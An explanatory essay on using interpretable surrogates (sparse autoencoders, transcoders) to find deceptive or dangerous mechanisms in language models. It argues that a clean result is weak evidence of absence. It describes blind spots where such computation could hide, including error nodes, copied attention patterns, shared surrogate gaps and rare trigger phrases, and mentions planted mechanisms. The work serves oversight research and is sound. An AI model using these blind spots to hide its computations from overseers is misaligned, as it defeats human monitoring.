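# Finding Dangerous Mechanisms with Interpretable Surrogates and Certifying Their Absence

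## Surrogates, fidelity and the two kinds of safety claim

An interpretable surrogate is a simpler, more readable model that researchers train to imitate all or part of a neural network, so that they can study it in the network's place. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by the computation inside it. This could help with safety because people who only observe what a language model writes can miss harmful behaviour that appears on rare inputs or stays hidden during testing. If they could read the steps behind the answers, they could look for the harmful ones directly. A *mechanism* is a causal sequence of internal steps by which a network produces a behaviour. Safety researchers are concerned with the mechanisms behind behaviours such as deception and sabotage.

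At present, though, researchers can mostly read only the surrogate. The *original network*, the trained network they want to make a safety claim about, is still largely opaque, so they have to infer what it contains from the surrogate. A dangerous mechanism in the surrogate is evidence that the original network has it too, but its absence from the surrogate is much weaker evidence that the original network lacks it, because the surrogate may have failed to copy it.

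### Why neurons make poor units

Most large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers at any point in the network are called activations, and the individual units inside the MLPs are called neurons.

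A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so labeling each neuron by what it responds to mostly fails. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe superposition as a network representing more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

A layer with two neurons can store three properties, A, B and C, if each has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes whichever property is present, so no single label fits that neuron. But if only B is present, measuring the activation along each direction gives 1 for B and −0.5 for the other two, and treating negative values as zero recovers B exactly. When B and C occur together, their directions partly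 cancel, and each measures 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as each property is rare, and most properties of text are rare.

Shi and colleagues add that neurons can also be polysemantic without any overlap, when directions are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. In both cases, the remedy is to look for better units than neurons.

### From sparse autoencoder to replacement model

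The first tool that supplies such units at scale is the *sparse autoencoder*, a surrogate that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features. A *feature* here is one unit of the surrogate, active on few inputs and usually labelled with a human concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, trace the idea to sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to decompose natural images. With $h$ for the activations at one place in the network, the sparse autoencoder computes

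$$\hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}),$$

where $z$ lists how active each feature is, $\sigma$ sets most of those entries to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes. There are several times more features than dimensions in $h$. Training pushes down the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ and at the same time penalises activity in $z$. Someone then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name, or has another language model do so.

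A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for a state. It gives a readable inventory of what is present at one point in the network, and leaves the step that produced it as opaque as before. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a surrogate for the step. Their *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input through a few active features:

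$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The form is almost the same as a sparse autoencoder's, but training compares the result with the MLP's output instead of its input.

This buys something that matters for safety claims. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher with sparse autoencoder features before and after an MLP, who finds on one input that a feature for Polish surnames switches on a later feature. Would English surnames switch it on too? Are there inputs on which the Polish feature is active and the later one stays silent? One experiment on one input cannot settle that. Between two transcoder features, by contrast, the direct influence at a given token is a product of two numbers: how active the earlier feature is on this input, and a fixed connection strength that anyone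 can compute from the weights without running any input at all. Part of the surrogate's wiring is thus readable for all inputs at once. (In practice the list of connections is messy. Pairs of features that are never active on the same text can still have large connection strengths, and those connections do nothing.)

In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer 5, for instance, is the sum of contributions from the features of layers 1 to 5. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) adopted this design at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* because it shortens the chains that a human has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing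 the signal to the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features of the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network really does strengthen the signal step by step, the surrogate gets the same result by a different route.

A *replacement model* is the original network with some parts swapped for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, and separately in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but kept the original attention blocks. The cross-layer transcoders had up to 30 million features in total, of which about a hundred (somewhat more in Haiku) were active on a typical token. When a replacement model runs on its own, it drifts away from the original because each layer's small errors become part of the next layer's input.

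### One prompt, made exact

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model until it agrees with the original on that prompt. One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

They first run the original network on this prompt and record all its internal values. They then fix the replacement model's attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values. The attention patterns determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one, and the scaling factors keep the activations in range. Finally, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from each MLP's recorded output and add the difference back as a constant, called an *error node*, which is specific to this prompt. For example, if the original MLP at some layer pushes the output towards "DAG" by 10 units (an invented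 figure) and the features account for 7, the error node supplies the missing 3. With all the error nodes in place, every activation and output probability matches the original network's exactly.

The researchers can then draw a graph of what influences what. On the acronym prompt, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the right letter in the right position, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". The error nodes in the graph have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph shows how they affect the answer but not what produced them. It also doesn't show what they represent.

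The match is exact by construction, so it is not evidence of the transcoder's quality. A transcoder that predicted zero everywhere would match just as well, because the error nodes would then contain the MLPs' entire output. The match also holds for only one prompt, and a new prompt needs new constants. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even on the original prompt, a perfect match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare this to approximating a curve near a single point, where the approximation agrees with the curve at that point but diverges from it further away.

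The explanation is incomplete at attention patterns as well as at error nodes. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence, although the model has to use the fact that its N is already on the page. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the model attends, and their method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. A deceptive computation could therefore hide in an error node, in a copied attention pattern, or behind a readable path that differs from the one the network actually uses. The term *unfaithful fraction* covers all three cases, meaning whatever the original network computes that the surrogate does not reproduce, or reproduces by other steps.

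### Three levels of fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate matches the original network on a stated measure and a stated set of inputs. The term means little unless both are specified, and a surrogate can score high on one measure and low on another.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) arrange such measures in ordered levels. They study when an openly available language model can stand in for a closed one that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. Unlike the surrogates above, theirs are therefore not trained on the target's activations, but the same levels apply to both kinds.

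The lowest-level measure, *prediction fidelity*, compares the two models' outputs. On yes-or-no questions, Chlenski and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. They then compute $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Attribution fidelity* compares how far each model's answer shifts when the researchers delete one sentence of the prompt, which tests whether the two models rely on the same evidence. *Mechanistic fidelity* compares how far and in which direction the models' internal states move under the same deletions, and which tokens the models attend to. *Cross-level fidelity* tests whether the surrogate's internals predict the target's responses.

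Models that give the same answer often base it on different parts of the text. Across pairs drawn from eleven models, tested on a standard set of reading questions called BoolQ, median prediction fidelity was 0.718. Median attribution fidelity was 0.451 when the researchers deleted sentences and 0.168 when they deleted single words.

The paper's own checks suggest that outputs are not always easier to match. Much of the agreement on outputs came from both models knowing the right answer. The two kinds of fidelity were about equal (0.407 and 0.429) on questions whose correct answer is "false", and their order reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. One kind of fidelity is not a substitute for the other, and a good score on ordinary questions may reflect little more than both models knowing the answers.

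Looking inside models does not automatically help, because two models can match on an internal measurement that has almost no bearing on why they answer as they do. Among the open models, average attention patterns agreed closely (median 0.904), but one model's attention explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in another's responses to deletions. The models also agreed well on the size of the internal shift after a deletion (0.843), but not on how closely that shift aligned with the direction that decides the answer (0.201).

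A surrogate's fidelity also varies between inputs, so one average does not describe them all. Chlenski and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o by measuring how often it identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. It was right 82 per cent of the time on the one-third of prompts where a single sentence strongly supported the surrogate's answer, and 47 per cent of the time on the rest. The surrogate's confidence in its answer did not indicate which prompts it was more reliable on.

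These figures come from models that different companies trained separately, and a transcoder fitted to a network's own activations may do much better or fail in other ways. But the same levels apply to it. Its output fidelity is how often the replacement model produces the same next token as the original network. To test responses to interventions, a researcher changes a feature in the replacement model, makes the corresponding change in the original network, and compares the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement here "mechanistic faithfulness". Fidelity of internal steps would mean that each arrow in the surrogate's graph corresponds to a step the network takes. No instrument measures this directly, and the best evidence for it comes from interventions, each of which tests one change on one input.

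### Two claims of different reach

Safety conclusions from a surrogate come in two forms. "The network has this mechanism" is an existence claim. "The network has no such mechanism" is a universal claim. If $D$ is the set of dangerous mechanisms and $X$ the set of inputs the network may receive, they read:

- existence: for some $m$ in $D$ and some $x$ in $X$, the network runs $m$ on $x$;
- absence: for every $m$ in $D$ and every $x$ in $X$, the network does not run $m$ on $x$.

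The claim that a model contains a dangerous mechanism and the claim that it contains none contradict each other, and they take very different work to establish. One confirmed instance is enough to prove that a dangerous mechanism exists. A claim of absence has to cover mechanisms that nobody has thought to describe, and more inputs than anyone could try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of just twenty tokens.

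Using a surrogate widens the gap between the two kinds of safety claim. A search of the surrogate produces a *finding* if it turns up a dangerous mechanism and a *clean result* if it doesn't. To turn a finding into a claim about the original network, a researcher only has to show that this one mechanism exists there, so the surrogate can be inaccurate everywhere else. Because the search has identified the mechanism and the inputs that trigger it, the researcher can intervene on the corresponding activations in the original network and see whether the behaviour changes.

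When a search of the surrogate finds no dangerous mechanism, researchers have nothing specific to check. To conclude that the original network has none, they must assume that every dangerous mechanism in it has a counterpart in the surrogate, that the inputs they studied would have triggered it, and that they would have recognised it. High average fidelity gives little support to the first assumption. A mechanism that operates on one prompt in a million barely affects an average over ordinary prompts, so a surrogate can omit it with no visible loss of accuracy.

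Barez and colleagues call this difficulty the proxy fidelity problem in the survey's chapter on open problems ("proxy" is their word for a surrogate). They argue that because two neural networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, a surrogate that reproduces the original's behaviour may have learned other mechanisms. It can therefore contain features and pathways that do not exist in the original network. So existence claims based on a surrogate need checking too, though researchers know how to check them.

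Turning to safety, Barez and colleagues argue that researchers who find no "deception circuits" in the surrogate cannot conclude that the original network has none, because the network can contain mechanisms that the surrogate lacks. The researchers can say only something like "we did not find the deception mechanism in the proxy model", which Barez and colleagues consider far from a useful guarantee.

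This argument is valid but narrower than it could be. The passage relies on one way a surrogate can fail, which is to produce the same output as the model by different steps. It omits the simpler case, in which the surrogate fails to reproduce part of the computation and the dangerous mechanism is in that part. Elsewhere in the survey, however, Barez and colleagues say that pathways found with cross-layer transcoders may cover only some of the underlying mechanism.

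The survey suggests two possible remedies. One is to run interchange interventions, in which a researcher takes an internal state from the network's run on one input, inserts it into the run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the surrogate predicts. The same comparison can serve as a training objective, so that the surrogate learns to match the network's responses to these interventions as well as its ordinary outputs. The other is a theoretical bound on how much the internal computation of the two models can differ, given how well the surrogate reconstructs the original. Such a bound would directly address the universal claim. The survey proposes it as a line of research but does not derive one, so a reader who knows a surrogate's reconstruction error still cannot calculate how much hidden computation that error allows.

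The passage also doesn't quantify how much evidence a clean result provides when it falls short of a guarantee. That depends on how often the same search finds a mechanism that is present, which researchers can estimate with *planted mechanisms*, harmful behaviours trained into a network on purpose. The same statement, "We did not find it", is some evidence of absence if the search catches nine in ten planted mechanisms, but almost none if it catches one in ten.

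## How far a finding and a clean result each shift the odds

Two probabilities determine how strong a finding or a clean result is as evidence about the original network. The *sensitivity* $s$ is the probability that the search yields a finding when the original network has the mechanism. The *false-positive rate* $f$ is the same probability when the original network lacks the mechanism. The values of $s$, $f$ and the starting probability in the examples below are illustrative. Real values of $s$ have to come from experiments such as those with planted mechanisms.

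If 500 of 10,000 networks (5 per cent) have a certain dangerous mechanism, a search with $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.02$ yields a finding for 300 of those 500 and a false alarm for 190 of the other 9,500. Of these 490 findings, 300 are correct, so a finding raises the probability that a network has the mechanism from 5 per cent to about 61 per cent. The remaining 9,510 networks get a clean result, but 200 of them have the mechanism, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 2.1 per cent.

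The general rule is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. If $p$ is the starting probability, a network has the mechanism and yields a finding with probability $ps$, and lacks it and yields a finding with probability $(1-p)f$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds after a finding, and the same step works for a clean result:

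$$\text{after a finding: } \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s}{f}, \qquad \text{after a clean result: } \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

The second factor in each product is the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the result multiplies the odds. In the example, a finding multiplies the odds by 30 and a clean result by about 0.41.

Neither ratio contains $p$, so two people who disagree about how likely the mechanism was initially can agree on how much the search should shift their odds, but their final probabilities may be far apart. Someone who started at 50 per cent would be at 97 per cent after a finding from this search, and still at 29 per cent after a clean result.

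The table starts from 5 per cent each time and varies the quality of the search.

| $s$ | $f$ | A finding multiplies the odds by | Probability after a finding | A clean result multiplies the odds by | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 61% | 0.41 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 21% | 0.92 | 4.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 21% | 0.0125 | 0.07% |

A finding from a search that catches only one mechanism in ten still carries some weight, because the search rarely raises a false alarm. A clean result barely lowers the probability that a mechanism is present, from 5 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

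### When a clean result is the stronger evidence

The last row of the table reverses the usual pattern. That search catches nearly everything and also raises a false alarm on one harmless network in five. A finding from it is worth about as much as a finding from the search with $s = 0.1$, but a clean result divides the odds by 80. (The comparison has to be in odds. In percentage points, a clean result can never take away more than the 5 points that were there to begin with.)

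The dividing line is easy to work out. A finding is the stronger evidence when $s/f$ is greater than $(1-f)/(1-s)$, the factor by which a clean result divides the odds. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

$$(s-f)(1-s-f) > 0.$$

Any useful search has $s$ greater than $f$, so the condition simplifies to $f < 1-s$. Findings are stronger evidence than clean results if the search raises false alarms less often than it misses real mechanisms. The usual asymmetry is therefore an empirical claim about these two error rates.

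The claim is plausible for searches of current surrogates, because error nodes and copied attention patterns leave so much computation unexplained. But whether it holds also depends partly on what researchers count as a finding. If they report one only when they can trace a whole causal path from input to harmful output, they will raise few false alarms but miss a great deal. If they report one whenever a feature has a worrying label, they will miss less but raise many more false alarms. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing, still produced features with plausible automatic labels. A search that accepted such labels as findings could have a high $f$ without a high $s$, in which case neither a finding nor a clean result would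 shift the odds much.

### A finding can be followed up

Even when the likelihood ratios favour clean results, findings have the advantage of giving researchers something specific to test on the original network. Suppose such a test confirms 90 per cent of real mechanisms and 5 per cent of spurious ones, and errs independently of the search. A confirmation then multiplies the odds by another 18. After a finding from the search with $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.02$, a confirmation raises the probability from 61 to about 97 per cent, while a failed test lowers it to about 14 per cent. Testing makes even the loose search with $f = 0.2$ useful, because a confirmation raises the probability after a finding from 21 to about 82 per cent.

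Researchers can therefore strengthen a weak finding by studying it further, but to strengthen a weak clean result they have to search again or in a different way.

### Why seven clean results are not seven times the evidence

Searching again seems like an easy way to do that. Training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder starts from random numbers, so a researcher can change the random seed, train another surrogate on the same network and repeat the search. If each clean result multiplies the odds by 0.41, seven of them multiply the odds by $0.41^7$, or about 0.002, and the probability falls from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

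That calculation assumes that the seven searches are independent given that the mechanism is present, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the next any more likely. For that to hold, the surrogates have to fail on different mechanisms, and merely differing from one another does not guarantee this.

Surrogates trained from different seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except for the seed, and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features had a close match. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42 per cent did, and after nine seeds about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features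 had good explanations. A single run therefore misses features that a researcher could have interpreted, which is a reason to train several autoencoders. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports this by showing that combining several can improve both reconstruction and performance on downstream tasks.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained many more autoencoders, 96 with 16,384 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 and found more overlap. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75 per cent of the time. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as models and autoencoders get larger. How the 75 per cent breaks down matters more for repeated searches. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few lay in between.

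The features that did not recur changed individually from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time, and that region had fewer dimensions than the one the recurring features occupied. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs mostly divide up a shared region in different ways. They reproduced the effect in a synthetic test with known features. The autoencoders recovered the region that certain true features spanned, but no individual learned feature reliably aligned with a true one. If a dangerous mechanism depended on a direction in such a region, each new seed would produce different features there, and someone who examined them one at a time could miss the mechanism every time.

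These unstable features could still matter for safety, even though Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Their labels often described surface details such as fragments of words, but a secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour is also a rare surface detail, and it would have little effect on an average over ordinary text.

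Other blind spots come from the surrogate's design, so changing the seed does not remove them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of sparse autoencoder is built on assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. Two related types, ReLU and JumpReLU, are built on the assumption that a flat boundary can separate each concept from everything else. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, some of which no flat boundary could isolate. They used the F1 score to measure how well each feature's activity picked out one cluster. The score combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector scores 1. Both types reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but neither got above 0.5 at any sparsity setting on a cluster that it could not.

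TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number $k$ of features active, have a different weakness. In a second test, on clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, they reconstructed a cluster well only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues built a new type, SpaDE, that scored 1 on both clusters in the first test, so changing an autoencoder's design can reveal structure that would stay hidden if only the seed changed. But SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts.

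Most current surrogate designs may share some limits. Networks seem to represent certain concepts as curved surfaces instead of single directions, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders in practice break such a surface into many local, partly redundant features. The surface's shape is then visible only when those features are examined together. All seven searches will also miss the mechanism if a researcher studies the surrogates on the same prompts and none of them triggers it.

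A small extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Let $b$ be the probability that a mechanism of the relevant kind, if present, lies in a blind spot common to all the surrogates. In that case the searches behave exactly as they would on a harmless network. Otherwise they err independently, each with sensitivity $s'$. After $n$ clean results the likelihood ratio is

$$b + (1-b)\left(\frac{1-s'}{1-f}\right)^{n}.$$

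The second term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but the first stays constant. With $b = 0.3$, setting $s' \approx 0.85$ keeps the overall sensitivity of each search at 0.6. One clean result then lowers the probability from 5 per cent to 2.1 per cent, as before. A second lowers it to 1.6 per cent, and after the seventh it is still about 1.6 per cent, more than 150 times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Even with $b = 0.01$, the probability could never fall below about 0.05 per cent, however many times the researcher repeated the search.

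Many combinations of $b$ and $s'$ give the same $s$, so a good estimate of $s$ for a single search does not determine $b$. To estimate how far seven clean results shift the odds, researchers need to know how often all seven searches miss the same mechanism.

Repeating the search also raises the chance of a false alarm. If false alarms are independent and a finding in any of the seven runs counts as a finding overall, $f$ rises from 2 to about 13 per cent. Even if the misses were also independent, so that the combined search caught almost everything, a finding would leave the probability at about 28 per cent instead of 61. As in the last row of the table, clean results would be stronger evidence and findings would be weaker evidence.

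### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Taken literally, this slogan contradicts the formulas, though people often quote it against clean results of every kind. If $s$ is greater than $f$, then $(1-s)/(1-f)$ is less than 1, so a clean result always lowers the probability. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Econlib quotes, defends the opposite slogan, that absence of evidence is always evidence of absence. He argues that the starting probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result, so if one result raises the probability, the other must lower it. In the first example above, 4.9 per cent of searches yield a finding and raise the probability to 61 per cent, while 95.1 per cent come back clean and lower it to 2.1 per cent, and the weighted average is 5 per cent. Yudkowsky adds that the drop may be very small, depending on how likely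 the cause was to produce the observation.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to doctors calling a clinical trial "negative", and treating the two treatments as equally good, when the trial was too small to have shown a difference. This is a more practical point than the title suggests if read literally. One trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800, and had only a 5 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if a worthwhile difference existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

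That trial had $s = 0.05$. At the conventional significance threshold, about 5 per cent of results are significant when there is no difference, so $f$ was also about 0.05. Both likelihood ratios were therefore about 1, and neither a significant nor a non-significant result would have shifted the odds much. In this case the slogan is literally true, or very nearly so.

Altman and Bland also describe a case where repetition helped. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five showed a significant benefit on their own, and doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value. Pooled, the trials showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. Pooling helped because most of the individual trials were too small, but adding seeds does not reduce an error that comes from the surrogate's design.

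Altman and Bland grant that nobody can prove the absence of a relation, but recommend looking for evidence against one when the question matters. A null result can provide strong evidence of this kind. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 null results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015, and finds that the evidence for no effect was strong on average, though it varied widely and was generally stronger in larger samples. In *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, a retrovirus specialist discusses a study that had looked for the virus XMRV in people with chronic fatigue syndrome and in healthy controls. The study's title claimed only an "absence of evidence", but the specialist thought this too modest given the properly blinded samples, and called the result firm evidence of absence.

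Philosophers of science have tried to defend the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in two ways. The first is to read it as saying that absence of evidence is typically only weak evidence of absence. The formulas support this reading only when $s$ is low. The second is to read it as a claim about objectivity. Someone with no well-founded probability for how often the evidence would appear may have private reasons to update, but has no objective evidence to offer others. A safety team that reports a clean result without measuring $s$ is in this position. The team may be right to feel reassured, but outsiders have no value of $s$ to put into the formula.

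Programmers have their own version of the slogan, which comes from Dijkstra's 1969 *Notes on Structured Programming*. Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, so engineers could test only a negligible fraction and might miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

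Suppose a bug affects a fraction $q$ of all multiplications, and an engineer checks $n$ of them at random. If the checks are reliable, a wrong product proves that there is a bug, so $f = 0$. The probability of missing the bug is $(1-q)^n$, which is also the likelihood ratio of a clean result. A clean result from a million checks practically rules out a bug that affects one product in a thousand. For a bug that affects one in a billion, the ratio is 0.999, so the same result is almost no evidence that the bug is absent, although such a circuit would get some 18 million products wrong. Testing therefore does provide evidence of absence, but mostly for common faults. Dijkstra's later wording, in *The Humble Programmer* (1972), is closer to this. It calls testing very effective for showing the presence of bugs and "hopelessly inadequate" for showing their absence.

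A clean result brings the probability to zero only if the test covers everything, which is $s = 1$ in the formula. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra acknowledges in *Notes on Structured Programming* that trying every input proves a function correct if it has finitely many inputs, and that even when there are infinitely many, tests prove it correct on the inputs they cover.

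Dijkstra's argument applied to a mechanism treated as a black box, and his remedy was to use its internal structure. In *Structured programming*, he wanted the proof of correctness to depend only on the program's text. In a neural network, the counterpart of that text is the original network's weights. Interpretability seems to follow Dijkstra's advice because it aims to look inside the network, but searching a surrogate does not involve reading the weights it replaces.

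## Checking that a mechanism found in the surrogate is in the network

A mechanism found in a surrogate may not exist in the original network, because the surrogate can reach the same outputs by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network simple enough that its computation is clear. Olah asks readers to treat this informal note like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting.

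### A feature that the network lacks

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The first term handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so each output depends only on its own input. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the two terms almost exactly.

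Olah then repeats one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, many times in the transcoder's training data. The network stays the same and treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder grows a new feature that adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Here $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three entries. With $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$ (invented values), the feature is silent unless that sum exceeds 2.5. On $p$ itself the sum is 3, and the feature supplies the whole answer, (1, 1, 1). Olah calls this a datapoint feature.

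The effect requires that the input recur in the transcoder's training data and that training penalise active features. The new feature lets the transcoder reproduce the network's output on $p$ with one active feature instead of three each time $p$ comes up. When Olah varied how often the input recurred and how strong the penalty was, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed.

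The saving also distorts the other features. If the ordinary feature for $x_1$ stayed active on $p$, the first output would be 2 instead of 1. With $p$ making up 5 per cent of the data, Olah found that the three ordinary features had rotated so that they were silent on $p$. One way to achieve this is to replace $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ with $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$. For inputs that are zero or positive, the transcoder's first output is then

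$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3) + \text{ReLU}(2(x_1+x_2+x_3) - 5).$$

| First three inputs | Network's first output | Transcoder's first output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.8, 1) | 1 | 0.7 |
| (1, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |

If most entries are zero, the training data consists largely of inputs like those in the first two rows, and the average error is small. But someone who read the transcoder's wiring would wrongly conclude both that the network recognises $p$ and that $x_2$ suppresses its response to $x_1$.

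Real text contains many repeated passages, and the training of large surrogates always includes some pressure towards sparsity. If a transcoder's training text contained many copies of a famous story about a lying computer, the transcoder might well learn a feature for that story, and someone might label it "AI deception". The feature could be an artefact of the transcoder's training, but language models memorise repeated passages too, so it could equally be faithful to the network. We can't tell which by examining the surrogate alone.

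Olah notes one thing that limits the problem. A transcoder replaces a single step of the network and has to match the result of that step, which leaves little room for a different method. (Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps, so they have more room.)

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

At $p$, the network and the transcoder give the same output but respond differently to small changes in the input. The *Jacobian* is the table of those responses, with the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ giving how fast output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three entries at $p$, the network and the datapoint feature have

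$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros off the diagonal mean that the network handles each entry separately. In the datapoint feature, every output depends on all three inputs.

Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds a training penalty for the squared difference between the two tables, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$. Calculating the full tables would take too much compute, so training instead compares how the two models respond to a small step in a random direction $v$, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\rVert^2$. Averaged over many directions, this is proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three entries stayed slightly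 rotated.

The remedy has two limits. First, a transcoder can match the Jacobian artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features change the Jacobian a lot while barely active, so they add almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. Olah found that a penalty closer to a plain count of active features reduces this problem. The second limit comes from superposition. If the network spreads one property over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that property and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons help to represent. A good transcoder should leave out the weak responses, so the match should not be perfect, and nobody has a rule for how close it should be.

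Evidence from real transcoders suggests the worry extends beyond toy models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and identified "neuron features", whose input and output weights both line up with those of a single neuron in the original MLP. These features accounted for more than half of all feature activity in late layers but very little in early ones. They also accounted for most of the transcoders' agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. The other features matched the Jacobian poorly and tended to change between training runs. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 94 per cent of neuron features reappeared under a different random seed, compared with about 9 per cent of the rest.

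Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. Their counts make this distinction less clear, because in the widest transcoders, with a million features, about half of the features that reappeared were not neuron features. Features that don't match neurons can also be informative. For example, transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases that almost no single neuron picked out. Still, a finding that rests on neuron features is easier to check, because a researcher can go straight to the corresponding neurons in the original network. Shabalin and Piotrowski also drew attribution graphs directly from neurons, without a trained surrogate, and found interpretable units for distress in Gemma 3 27B. Repeating a worrying trace with neurons would show whether it depends on the transcoder.

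### Fresh inputs

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis on inputs that were not used in the search, because a search over many features will find some that fit by chance. Suppose a researcher compares 16,384 features on honest and deceptive texts and keeps every feature whose activity differs at the 1 per cent significance level. Even if none of the features is related to deception, about 164 will pass, and only one or two of those will pass again on new texts.

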